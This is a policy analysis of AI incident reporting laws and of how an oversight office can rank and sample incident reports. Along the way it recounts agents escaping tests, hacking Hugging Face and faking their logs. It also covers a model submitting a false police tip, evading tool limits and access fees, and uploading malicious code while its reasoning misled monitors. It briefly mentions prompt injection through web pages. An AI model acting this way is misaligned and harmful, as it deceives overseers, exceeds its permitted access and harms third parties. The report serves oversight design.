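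It is much less clear whether the deception had to be reported. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not the falsification of its own logs. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company without instructions look like good evidence that it did. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and the law sets no baseline for the increase, so a competent lawyer could defend either conclusion. Snow also spoke before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their investigation in late August, so Cal OES may not have known about the faked logs.

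EU authorities heard more directly from OpenAI, which notified them of the breach, according to the summary of GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The brief does not describe what the company told them. OpenAI may not have been required to notify them, because the AI Act exempts testing before release. If the Code applied, its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have fitted the event much better than anything in SB 53. But Kara notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

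METR and Redwood were able to investigate because OpenAI allowed it, on terms that Mission Local describes. The researchers could examine 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards worked, how far its security failed, or how effectively it responded. Their report therefore explains much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's.

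California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since pursued those omitted questions. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported on 2 October that his office had opened an investigation and then served a subpoena. The state sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's argument that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable", and CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) describes a similar complaint about missing safeguards. The state's lawyers therefore did take up a case below the reporting threshold, but only after it had become public. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, or OpenAI had kept quiet, SB 53 as Cal OES reads it would not have brought the case to the state's attention.

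### Ten incidents against eight criteria

One breach might be an odd case that no sensible law would anticipate. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for more general weaknesses. They drew eight criteria from AI law and the rules for disease outbreaks, banking, aviation and other fields, and arranged them as a flowchart. The flowchart covers whether AI caused the event, whether the event belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be reversed. Three kinds of event skip most of the chart and count as urgent before anyone is hurt: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control.

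They then ran ten incidents through the chart, using the evidence available at different times, and varied details such as the number of countries involved to see when the result would change. Five came out as "escalate", meaning they needed international coordination. These included a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool, and the large number of sexualised images generated by Grok. Two came out as "alert". In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

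The chart's result for the remaining three was "discard". These were an alleged plot to make the poison ricin (nobody had confirmed a role for AI), the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, and a school shooting. Before the shooting, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. Discarding this case is correct under the criteria because AI had not caused the shooting, but a regulator would surely want to know about it because the alleged failure was in how a company handled a warning.

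Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses from this exercise and a reading of the laws. One is that most reporting duties begin only after confirmed harm, even where a developer can see the dangerous act but not its consequences. For example, a company may know that its model explained how to make a nerve agent but not learn what the user did next. International health rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case.

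The laws also assess events one at a time. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, and each might count as a moderate harm by itself. EU rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

Some reporting thresholds are too vague for a company to apply, and others are too high to catch much. An engineer cannot easily tell from a log whether fundamental rights were breached. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but exclude a lot of serious harm. The banking rules fall between the two, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

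The last weakness of reporting thresholds is that they don't suit harms with no beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI would have to report constantly if this counted as an incident, but otherwise the harm would go unreported. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes instead. For instance, if 0.07 per cent were the usual level and the tolerance were a quarter above it, a company would report when the share passed 0.0875 per cent. Regulators would first need an agreed definition of the harm and enough data to establish the usual level.

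The study is more useful for explaining weaknesses than for measuring them. The researchers ran the ten incidents through their own chart, not through SB 53 or the AI Act, so the results do not show what share of incidents either law would miss. They also had no independent list of incidents that should have been escalated. The scoring left room for judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. For example, they rated the Grok and ChatGPT cases "escalate" on severity, which requires level 4 of 5, although they say neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm.

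They understate the problem by quoting SB 53 as covering stolen weights that lead to property damage. That wording, which FindLaw reproduces, comes from the law's whistleblower provisions. The definition that governs company reports covers stolen weights only when the theft leads to death or bodily injury.

The Hugging Face breach would have been urgent under the study's chart as soon as OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped, whatever the agents did afterwards.

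### Should companies report near misses?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near misses, and examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. AI law has mostly not followed this definition. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found no duty to report near misses in the jurisdictions they studied, and noted the same gap in California. The Hugging Face breach was more than a near miss, since agents broke into another company, but SB 53 treats it like one because nobody was hurt.

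Kara recommends seven changes. Companies would have to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The most serious cases would go to independent investigators. Developers would keep specified data, and it would become easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Governments would pilot a "safe harbor", a promise of lenient treatment for companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that the repairs happened, and the whole industry would learn from the incidents.

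Widening the definition of a reportable event to include what happens in training and testing is the only one of Kara's proposals certain to increase the number of reports. Independent investigations would add work on a few reports, while preserved data and traceable agents should save analysts time on nearly all of them. A government worried about workload could therefore adopt much of Kara's list without changing the reporting threshold.

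The best argument for also changing the threshold is what happened in May, when OpenAI detected irregular activity. If it had been obliged to report this within California's 15 days, the state would have had a report by mid-June, before the period that METR and Redwood examined. The report might not have helped much, because an analyst might have read a few lines about odd agent behaviour and filed them without following up. Cal OES also has no explicit power under SB 53 to stop a test, only a duty to review reports. Still, it could have asked in July whether the problem had gone away.

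Companies have too little reason to volunteer such reports. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see nearly all the early signs of danger but have the weakest incentive to pass them on. Public disclosure improved after the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes within days, none of which triggered SB 53. These disclosures were voluntary, however, and companies can stop making them at any time.

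SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given California a wider test. It defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). A model could meet this test through autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes it would have covered the breach. That seems likely, though lawyers would have argued about "demonstrably" much as they can now argue about "materially". By August, OpenAI itself was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

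The case against wider reporting starts with the work it creates. The company has to reconstruct each event and have a lawyer check the account, and the oversight office has to read it. The amount of work depends almost entirely on which events the law requires companies to report. Suppose a state office has three analysts, who provide 60 analyst-days a month. Examining the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October, at five days each, would take them 95 analyst-days, or about seven weeks. If a broader definition brought in 20,000 agent episodes, the first reading would take them 1,250 analyst-days, or almost 21 months.

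Software could read many of the reports, but it could mistakenly overlook an important one. Critics of wider reporting worry about important reports getting lost among the rest at least as much as they worry about the cost.

### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts formally modeled the worry in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), a paper on money laundering. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and governments use the reports to choose whom to investigate. A bank can never be sure that a transaction is criminal. It pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but a needless report costs it very little. The higher the fine, the less suspicious a transaction has to be before the bank reports it.

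In symbols, a bank reports when

p × F > c

where p is the probability that the transaction is criminal, F is the fine the bank expects if it fails to report a criminal one, and c is the cost of a report. Suppose a report costs £100. The bank has 100 transactions with a 50 per cent chance of being criminal, 1,000 with a 5 per cent chance and 20,000 with a 0.5 per cent chance. The police can investigate 100 reports, and cannot tell from a report how suspicious the bank really was, so they choose at random.

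| Fine | The bank reports if the chance exceeds | Reports | Criminal transactions reported | Criminal transactions the police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| £10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | 9 |
| £100,000 | 0.1% | 21,100 | 200 | 1 |

In the model, a hundredfold increase in the fine puts four times as many crimes in the files but cuts the number the police find from fifty to about one. Takáts argued that American experience fitted this result, since banks filed many more reports as fines rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things also changed in those years, so the trend is suggestive at best. The proposed remedies were lower fines and a fee for each report, both of which make banks think before filing.

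The model applies only if staying silent has worse consequences than reporting, reports look alike, and there are far more reports than anyone can investigate. A handful of AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

At present, failing to report an incident probably costs a company less than reporting it. New York and Illinois cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and apply it only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Reporting can cost much more than the staff time it takes because, as McGregor argued, a report may help somebody sue. If a company expects a report to add $2 million to its legal costs, a $1 million fine will not give it enough reason to file, even when it is certain that an incident occurred. All three states exempt these reports from public-records laws, which lowers the risk, but a court might still order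 a company to hand over its own copy. The present laws therefore risk producing too few reports, though a large increase in fines combined with a vague definition of a near miss could produce too many.

Reports from AI companies also need not look alike. An anti-money-laundering unit receives reports from a great many banks about customers it has never met, whereas an AI office deals with perhaps a dozen developers and can call any of them. It could require each company to rank its own reports and attach the relevant logs. A company that marked everything as urgent would soon lose the office's trust. The state laws require only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short statement and, in most cases, a note of whether the model was in internal use. With forms that brief, the office would find it hard to tell a report of a serious escape from a defensive filing.

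The comparison with banks holds best for the volume of reports. Even a few companies can generate many reports when each runs huge numbers of agents and software can flag every odd action.

A mixed system avoids most of the problem. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Jeanmarie, a supporter of a federal database of AI incidents, proposes mandatory reports for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary ones for near misses and operational failures. The Hugging Face breach shows that this split would leave out too much unless companies also had to report some events that hurt nobody. A company can recognise three such events without guessing at their consequences: an agent escaping its test environment, entering somebody else's system without authorisation, and falsifying logs. Companies could cover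 lesser episodes in a regular summary with counts, and face penalties for lying in it but not for each omission.

The company would still decide which episodes were minor, so the office would need a right to check those decisions. Each quarter it could draw 50 episodes at random from the company's own records and spend half a day on each, which would take 25 analyst-days. If the company had classed 20,000 episodes as minor and the office found nothing serious in its sample, it could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1,200 of them (6 per cent) were serious. Checking 500 and again finding nothing serious would lower that limit to about 120, but would take 250 analyst-days. Sampling can catch a company that routinely classes serious episodes as minor, but it will usually miss a single hidden one, which the office would still depend on a whistleblower or a victim to report.

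## Rules for ranking cases when not all can be examined

An oversight body that receives more cases than it can examine has to choose among them. An office with no written rule still follows one in practice, such as taking cases in order of arrival or starting with those the minister asked about. The choice of rule can matter more than a large increase in staff.

### Five ways to choose

Taking cases in order of arrival is the simplest rule. It needs no judgement, so ranking takes no analyst time, and nobody can accuse the office of favouritism. It works well when cases are about equally important and lose little by waiting, but reports about AI vary enormously in both importance and urgency. During a surge, a report of an agent that is still inside a hospital's network would wait behind three weeks of complaints about rude chatbots. A company that wanted to delay scrutiny could also send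 fifty trivial reports ahead of a serious one.

The office could instead start with the case where the most harm has occurred. Victims have a claim to an explanation, and past harm is easier to measure than possible harm. But an investigation can't undo past harm, so ranking by severity makes sense only if past harm indicates how much future harm an investigation would prevent. Often it does, because a fault that has killed once may kill again. Past harm is a poor guide when everyone knows the cause of a terrible accident and the company has already withdrawn the product. Ranking by severity also puts every near miss last, however bad it could have been.

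A third rule ranks cases by the harm that an investigation would avert for each analyst-day it takes:

V = (p × H × r) / d

Cases can be ranked by pHr/d, the expected harm that an investigation would avert per analyst-day. Here p is the chance that the event happens again if nobody investigates, H is the harm if it does, r is the share of that risk an investigation would remove, and d is the number of analyst-days needed. Suppose a delivery robot caused £5 million of damage and its maker has since scrapped the model, leaving a 1 per cent chance that the fault survives in another product. Twenty days' work would halve that chance, averting an expected £25,000 of damage, or £1,250 a day. Suppose also that a hospital's scheduling agent deleted a ward's records, which a technician restored from a backup in ten minutes. If there is a 10 per cent chance of the same thing happening somewhere without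 a backup, at a cost of £2 million, and four days' work would halve that chance, the investigation would avert an expected £100,000, or £25,000 a day. The hospital case should rank higher, even though the deletion did no lasting harm, because each day spent on it would avert twenty times as much expected harm.

Nobody knows the probability p, and estimates of it for unusual cases are largely guesses, so the highest estimates will include many that are too high. When the harm is extreme, a tiny probability can decide the ranking. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 trillion has the same expected loss as an even chance of losing £2 million, but no analyst can reliably distinguish one in a million from one in a hundred million.

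If the office will eventually get to every case, it only has to decide the order. The cμ rule from queueing theory divides each case's daily cost of delay by the days of work it needs, and the office starts with the case that has the highest result. Suppose case A costs £10,000 for every day until the office finishes it and needs five days of work, while case B costs £4,000 a day and needs one. The results are £2,000 for A and £4,000 for B, so the office starts with B. The total cost is then £4,000 for B and £60,000 for A, or £64,000. Starting with A would cost £50,000 for A and £24,000 for B, or £74,000.

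An investigation may also be worth doing if its lessons would improve later tests, warnings or rules. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents in a way that helps in judging how widely a lesson would apply. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions, and can produce a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors belong to the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it. Either can lead to a cognitive error, in which the agent misreads the situation or decides badly.

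If a web page tricks an agent into leaking a customer's address, an analyst usually can't tell at first whether the page is just one dangerous page or the developer's filter misses such tricks everywhere the agent runs, which would be far more useful to know. The developer may not know either. When an April 2025 update made one of OpenAI's models flatter its users, the company thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

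Ezell and colleagues also list what an investigator needs: the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. A case without logs is unlikely to teach much, however alarming it is, so checking whether the logs exist is a quick first step. The main danger in ranking cases by what they can teach is that analysts will drift towards cases they find interesting, even though a lesson is useful only if a tester, a company or a legislator acts on it.

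The fifth option is to draw cases at random, which requires no view about which cases matter. Most draws would be trivial, so it would be foolish to spend the whole month this way, but random draws are valuable as a small supplement to another rule.

### A hundred analyst-days

Suppose an office has 100 analyst-days and 75 cases waiting. The values below are points on a single scale that combines the harm an investigation would prevent with what the office would learn from it.

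| Kind of case | Number | Days each | Value each | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor reports of harm | 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serious incidents | 10 | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Near misses | 5 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |

Examining everything would take 190 days, so almost half the work has to go undone.

| Rule | Cases examined | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 60 minor, 5 serious | 90 |
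| Harmful events only, worst first | 10 serious, 20 minor | 130 |
| Order of arrival, with all kinds mixed | About half of each kind | About 130 |
| Highest value per day first | 5 near misses, 6 serious, 2 minor | 173 |

Ranking by value per day achieves a third more than ranking by severity with the same staff. Even with 40 per cent more analysts, enough to examine all seventy harmful events, the office that examines only those events would still reach only 150. In this example, ranking by severity does no better than order of arrival, because ignoring near misses cancels the benefit of the time saved by putting off minor reports. Clearing the short cases first gives the worst result, but it is tempting for any manager judged by the number of files closed.

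The ranking depends on the value of a near miss, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. If a near miss is worth less than 15 points, serious incidents go first. At 10 points instead of 20, for example, the value of near misses falls to 1.0 point per day, and the best plan is ten serious incidents and two near misses, for 140 points.

A wrong estimate can make the more sophisticated rule worse than the crude one. An office that believes near misses are worth 20 points when they are worth 10 will get 123 points, fewer than the 130 it would get by examining only harmful events. The opposite mistake is less serious. An office that believes they are worth 10 when they are worth 20 will get 160 out of a possible 173, because it still examines two near misses. An office that is unsure of its figures should therefore examine a few near misses each month and revise its estimate based on what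 it finds.

Grouping cases before ranking them can also help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether repeated occurrences of the same failure should count as one incident or many. Suppose that 40 of the 60 minor reports describe one fault in one product, and that an analyst could find the common cause in five days. These reports are the least valuable in the pile when examined singly, but examining them as a group earns the same 20 points in five days, or 4 a day. That puts them ahead of everything else and raises the best total to 182.5.

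### Why some cases should come from a lottery

When an office examines only the cases it ranks highest, it doesn't learn the true value of the rest, and better estimates can't remove this flaw. Suppose it sorts 1,000 reports into 100 that look suspicious and 900 that look routine. It examines the suspicious ones and finds that 30 are serious. The office can't judge its ranking from this 30 per cent success rate alone, because the other 900 reports might contain no serious cases or a hundred.

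If the office examines 60 of the routine reports at random and finds six serious ones, its best estimate is that 10 per cent of the pile, or 90 reports, are serious. That would be three times as many as it found by following its suspicions. The estimate is rough, since the sample is consistent with anything from about 35 to 185 serious reports, but even 35 would mean that the office is overlooking more than it catches. It could then look for what the six had in common and change what it treats as suspicious. Without the sample, each year's investigations would seem to confirm its existing suspicions.

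A random draw lowers the expected total only slightly. In the 100-day example, reserving ten days for the draw leaves 90 days, enough for five near misses and five serious incidents, worth 160 points. The ten days cover six or seven of the remaining 65 cases, which add about 9 points on average by the office's own estimates. The office gives up about 4 points out of 173 to find out whether those estimates are right.

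The draw has to be properly random, because a manager who picks cases by eye will avoid the dull ones. An office can still draw more heavily from the groups where a missed case would do the most damage, provided that it records each case's chance of selection. A case with a 1 in 20 chance then counts as twenty cases in the estimate.

This method would suit California's reports from the public, which officials are not required to review. People submit them through the portal listed on the page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If the office sampled even one in twenty of these reports, it would learn what it loses by postponing the rest.

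### What a surge does to the queue

Waiting times rise much faster than the number of cases once an office is nearly full. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random moments at an average rate of λ a month, and the office works on one at a time and can finish an average of μ a month. The average wait before anyone starts on a case is

W = ρ / (μ − λ)

where ρ is utilisation, the fraction of the office's capacity in use, or λ/μ. With capacity for 20 cases a month and 16 arriving, utilisation is 0.8 and the average wait is 0.8/4, or 0.2 months, about six days. If arrivals rise to 19, the wait becomes 0.95/1, or 0.95 months, about four weeks. Nineteen per cent more cases have made the wait almost five times as long. At 20 arrivals a month there is no stable average at all, and the backlog keeps growing.

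The reason is that cases arrive in bunches, and only spare capacity can clear the resulting backlog. The office had room for four extra cases a month and now has room for one. The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue this close to capacity can take years to reach. It also assumes that cases arrive independently, but AI incidents don't, because one company's disclosure prompts others to search their own records. Suppose 40 cases arrive in one month and arrivals then return to 16. The office ends that month with 20 extra cases, and with room for four a month it needs five months to clear them.

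Moving urgent cases to the front of the queue changes which cases wait longest but not the average wait, as long as urgent cases take no more or less work than the others. If four of the 19 monthly cases are urgent, they wait an average of 0.06 months, or less than two days, and the other fifteen wait 1.19 months. If staff or companies mark fifteen cases as urgent, those wait 0.19 months and the remaining four wait 3.8. The average over all 19 cases is 0.95 months either way. An "urgent" label is therefore useful only if the office limits it to a small share of cases.

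If the office closes three of the 19 cases unread each month, the average wait returns to 0.2 months. Many officials would find this uncomfortable, since one of the three may matter. But if the office refuses to drop any, every case waits four weeks, including the one with an agent still at large. The office can choose the three with the lowest value per day and include them in the random draw.

### What the proposals of 2026 add

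Most of these rules require estimating a value for each case, which takes time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial shortcut by judging kinds of incident instead of individual ones. The idea comes from epidemiology, where officials have to act on late and incomplete counts of the sick. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health agencies therefore decided which phase an outbreak was in and matched their measures to it. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident, and the last column below shows one way to apply them to a set of cases.

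| Phase | Pattern | Consequence for ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody can detect them | There are no cases to rank |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents, at a low rate for the amount of use | Examine nearly every case |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls | Examine enough cases quickly to find common causes |
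| Endemic, unmitigated | A high and stable rate | Sample, and spend the time on remedies |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate and less severe harm | Sample to check that controls still work |
| Rare, mitigated | Few incidents, mostly mild | Examine anything unusual |

The phases depend on rates rather than raw counts, because counts also rise with use and press attention. If reported crashes of self-driving cars double from 20 to 40 while the distance they drive triples, the reported crash rate per mile has fallen by a third, even though the raw count suggests the cars have become more dangerous.

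Self-driving cars provide a rare chance to check such figures because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared those records with 75 incidents the AI Incident Database had collected from the media between 2014 and early 2025. More than half of the months had no incident, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. The researchers corrected the counts for delay and distance and tried to identify the phases statistically. They judged the result inadequate and concluded that a panel of experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as an aid.

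The methods support this candid conclusion. The researchers set the number of hidden states in their main model to six, to match their six phases, because the data were too sparse to choose a number formally. The use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people) can't be measured in miles, so they estimated it from the stars that programmers had given to eight software projects on GitHub. Those stars are a better measure of programmers' interest than of the number of fakes.

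A phase is most useful for setting a default value. An office could give every case in a rapidly expanding category a high value without debating each one, and lower it when the panel moves the category to another phase. Under the model, categories that involve critical infrastructure or vulnerable people would also keep fixed rules, regardless of the statistics. But a panel that works from press reports with delays of that length will notice a fast-moving problem late, and the first phase doesn't help with risks that haven't yet caused an incident.

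The public also pays attention to such declarations. Abraham and colleagues mention a post on the incident database's blog that said deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later The Guardian reported, under a headline that called the post a study, that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether triage should follow a common standard. With shared severity levels, an official in New York could see that California had already examined the same fault. A common order of priority is riskier, because every office would then neglect the same cases, and companies would soon learn which wording keeps a report near the bottom. Standardising the information in reports while letting offices rank cases differently would keep most of the benefit. The paper's proposals for reports mostly standardise information in this way. A first report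 would get a number that links it to later ones, and the reporter would mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown so that an analyst could tell a confirmed small harm from an estimated large one.

The paper also notes that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. An office therefore has almost no data for estimating what a near miss is worth, the figure that decided the ranking in the 100-day example. Wider mandatory reporting would supply this data, though Sidhu and colleagues warn of the extra work for authorities.

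*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats triage as one of the early design choices under California's law that will shape how the state manages risks "for years to come". This is plausible, because new staff and any sorting software will learn from the first year's decisions. One of the report's authors has since joined Cal OES and another has moved to Anthropic, so its advice will have readers in both government and industry.

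The report describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people unprotected. If so, Cal OES has a good reason to rank cases partly by how much can be learned from them. An emergency agency would tend to rank them by damage, which is right for wildfires but would leave the legislature with little evidence about dangers that have not yet caused damage.

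### The false tip in Philadelphia

The rules rank one case from July 2026 very differently, because it did almost no harm. Late on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, and offered to be contacted. The police system marked the message as spam, and it never reached a detective, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

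Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Two days afterwards, Anthropic published the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also described other cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

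An office that ranked cases by harm done would put the tip last and probably never open it. If the office took cases in order of arrival, the tip would wait behind whatever else came in that week. If the tip were one of 60 minor reports and the office drew six at random, it would have a one in ten chance of being examined.

The harm that an investigation would avert depends on how often agents submit false forms, which is missing from the public account. Suppose that agents of all kinds submit 10,000 a year, that one in a hundred reaches an official and wastes £300 of working time, and that three days of investigation would lead to a fix that halves the problem. The investigation would avert £15,000 a year, or £5,000 per analyst-day. If agents submit only 100 such forms a year, it would avert £50 per analyst-day. An analyst can't tell from the tip which figure is closer, so it would be better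 to spend the first half-day asking Anthropic and two other developers how many forms their agents have sent, and then decide whether to go on.

Investigators may learn more from this case than its harm suggests. ABC News reported that Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. If that gap was the whole cause, one extra line would fix the problem. But if the model tends to make up facts whenever a form asks for them, the fault is in the model and affects many other users. To tell which is true, investigators would need the logs and repeated trials in which they give the model similar forms with better instructions. The case also shows that a safeguard can delay discovery, since the spam filter that prevented harm also kept the victim from noticing.

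Still, Anthropic had already done much of the work and published the main facts, so an oversight body would gain only what it could add. In October, it could reasonably have spent a day or two on the count and the trials, far less than the ten days a near miss takes in the earlier example. A second false tip from the same model would be worth even less time, unless it came after Anthropic had corrected the instructions.

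### How far software can do the first sorting

Anthropic's searches of its own records in 2026 are good evidence of what AI can do as a first reader. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so a regulator that relied on victims' reports would not have heard from either.

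The fast search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, Anthropic disclosed in September. The company discovered the set in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. At half an hour each, a hundred people would have needed about 24 years to read just the flagged transcripts, so there was no full human review to compare with Claude's.

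Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test. A search that misses 40 per cent of incidents would still find all four about 13 per cent of the time. A search also finds mainly what its designers thought to look for. This one targeted break-ins, so it might have missed the false tip, a polite message on a police form, if that transcript was in the set at all. Anthropic found the tip 19 days after publishing the results.

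A more worrying error occurs when software treats the claims it reads as true. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, its model Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' written reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. People at Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had said it believed its targets were simulated. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. An office that sorts companies' reports could make the same mistake, since each report includes the company's own explanation. It could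 have the software assess the logged actions first without the explanation, then with it, and compare the results.

Even with accurate sorting software, an oversight body must trade off missed cases against false alarms, and Sidhu and colleagues list this trade-off among the field's open problems. Suppose 200 of 20,000 episodes are serious, and an analyst needs half a day to check each episode the software flags.

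| Setting | Serious cases flagged | Serious cases missed | False alarms | Analyst-days to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 95% of serious cases and 2% of the rest | 190 | 10 | 396 | 293 |
| Sensitive: flags 99% of serious cases and 10% of the rest | 198 | 2 | 1,980 | 1,089 |

The sensitive setting catches eight additional serious cases, but each takes almost 100 analyst-days. Analysts may still miss some of the eight, because they start to skim when they see ten false alarms for every real case. The strict setting is better for most offices, unless a single missed case could be catastrophic.

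Software also repeats its mistakes, so a model that misreads a certain kind of report will misread all reports of that kind. If analysts have different blind spots, one may notice in a later report a fault that another overlooked. An oversight body would probably have to buy its sorting software from a company it oversees, and might end up using Claude to sort reports about Claude. It would help to run two models from different developers and have a person review the reports on which they disagree, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

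People outside the monitoring system remain an important source of incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Many of these incidents were presumably service failures that hurt nobody, so the figure may not apply to harms. It also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

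The safest tasks to give software are ones a person can check quickly, such as grouping reports of the same fault, finding missing dates and assigning a provisional category. Abraham and colleagues used a language model to assign provisional categories to all 1,200 incidents then in the database. Letting software discard cases is riskier because nobody sees the mistakes. An office can measure some of these mistakes by mixing disguised copies of old serious cases into the incoming reports and counting how many the software flags. Planted cases test only for kinds of failure that the staff already know, so the office still needs its random draw to find other kinds.

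## What older safety regulators learned from backlogs

For decades, safety agencies in other industries have received more reports than they could investigate. Auditors and researchers have reviewed some of the cases these agencies set aside, leaving a record of what particular sorting methods missed. AI oversight does not yet have such a record.

### Two readers for every aviation report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) describes how a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those of other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which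 regulates American aviation, therefore paid NASA to collect and share reports of such events, starting in April 1976.

The system is voluntary and confidential, and NASA has no power to punish anyone who reports. The FAA also waives fines and suspensions for people who break a rule by accident and report it within ten days. The waiver doesn't apply if the event involved a crime or a crash, or if the person had another violation in the previous five years. The crying-wolf model predicts many defensive reports under these terms, since filing takes about half an hour and may save a pilot's licence.

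NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how much further work it should get. They combine reports of the same event, call the reporter if something is unclear, and alert whoever can fix a hazard. Every analyst has at least ten years' experience in a job such as flying, air traffic control or aircraft maintenance, according to Hooey.

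Analysts can read every report because the first reading is short. If it takes five minutes, 816 readings a day take 68 hours, a day's work for eight or nine people. At that pace, having two analysts each read 20,000 AI agent episodes would take about 417 analyst-days in total, a third of the time needed for one analyst to spend half an hour on each. But an agent's log is much longer than a pilot's account of one flight, so analysts could work this quickly only if companies wrote a short, honest narrative of each episode.

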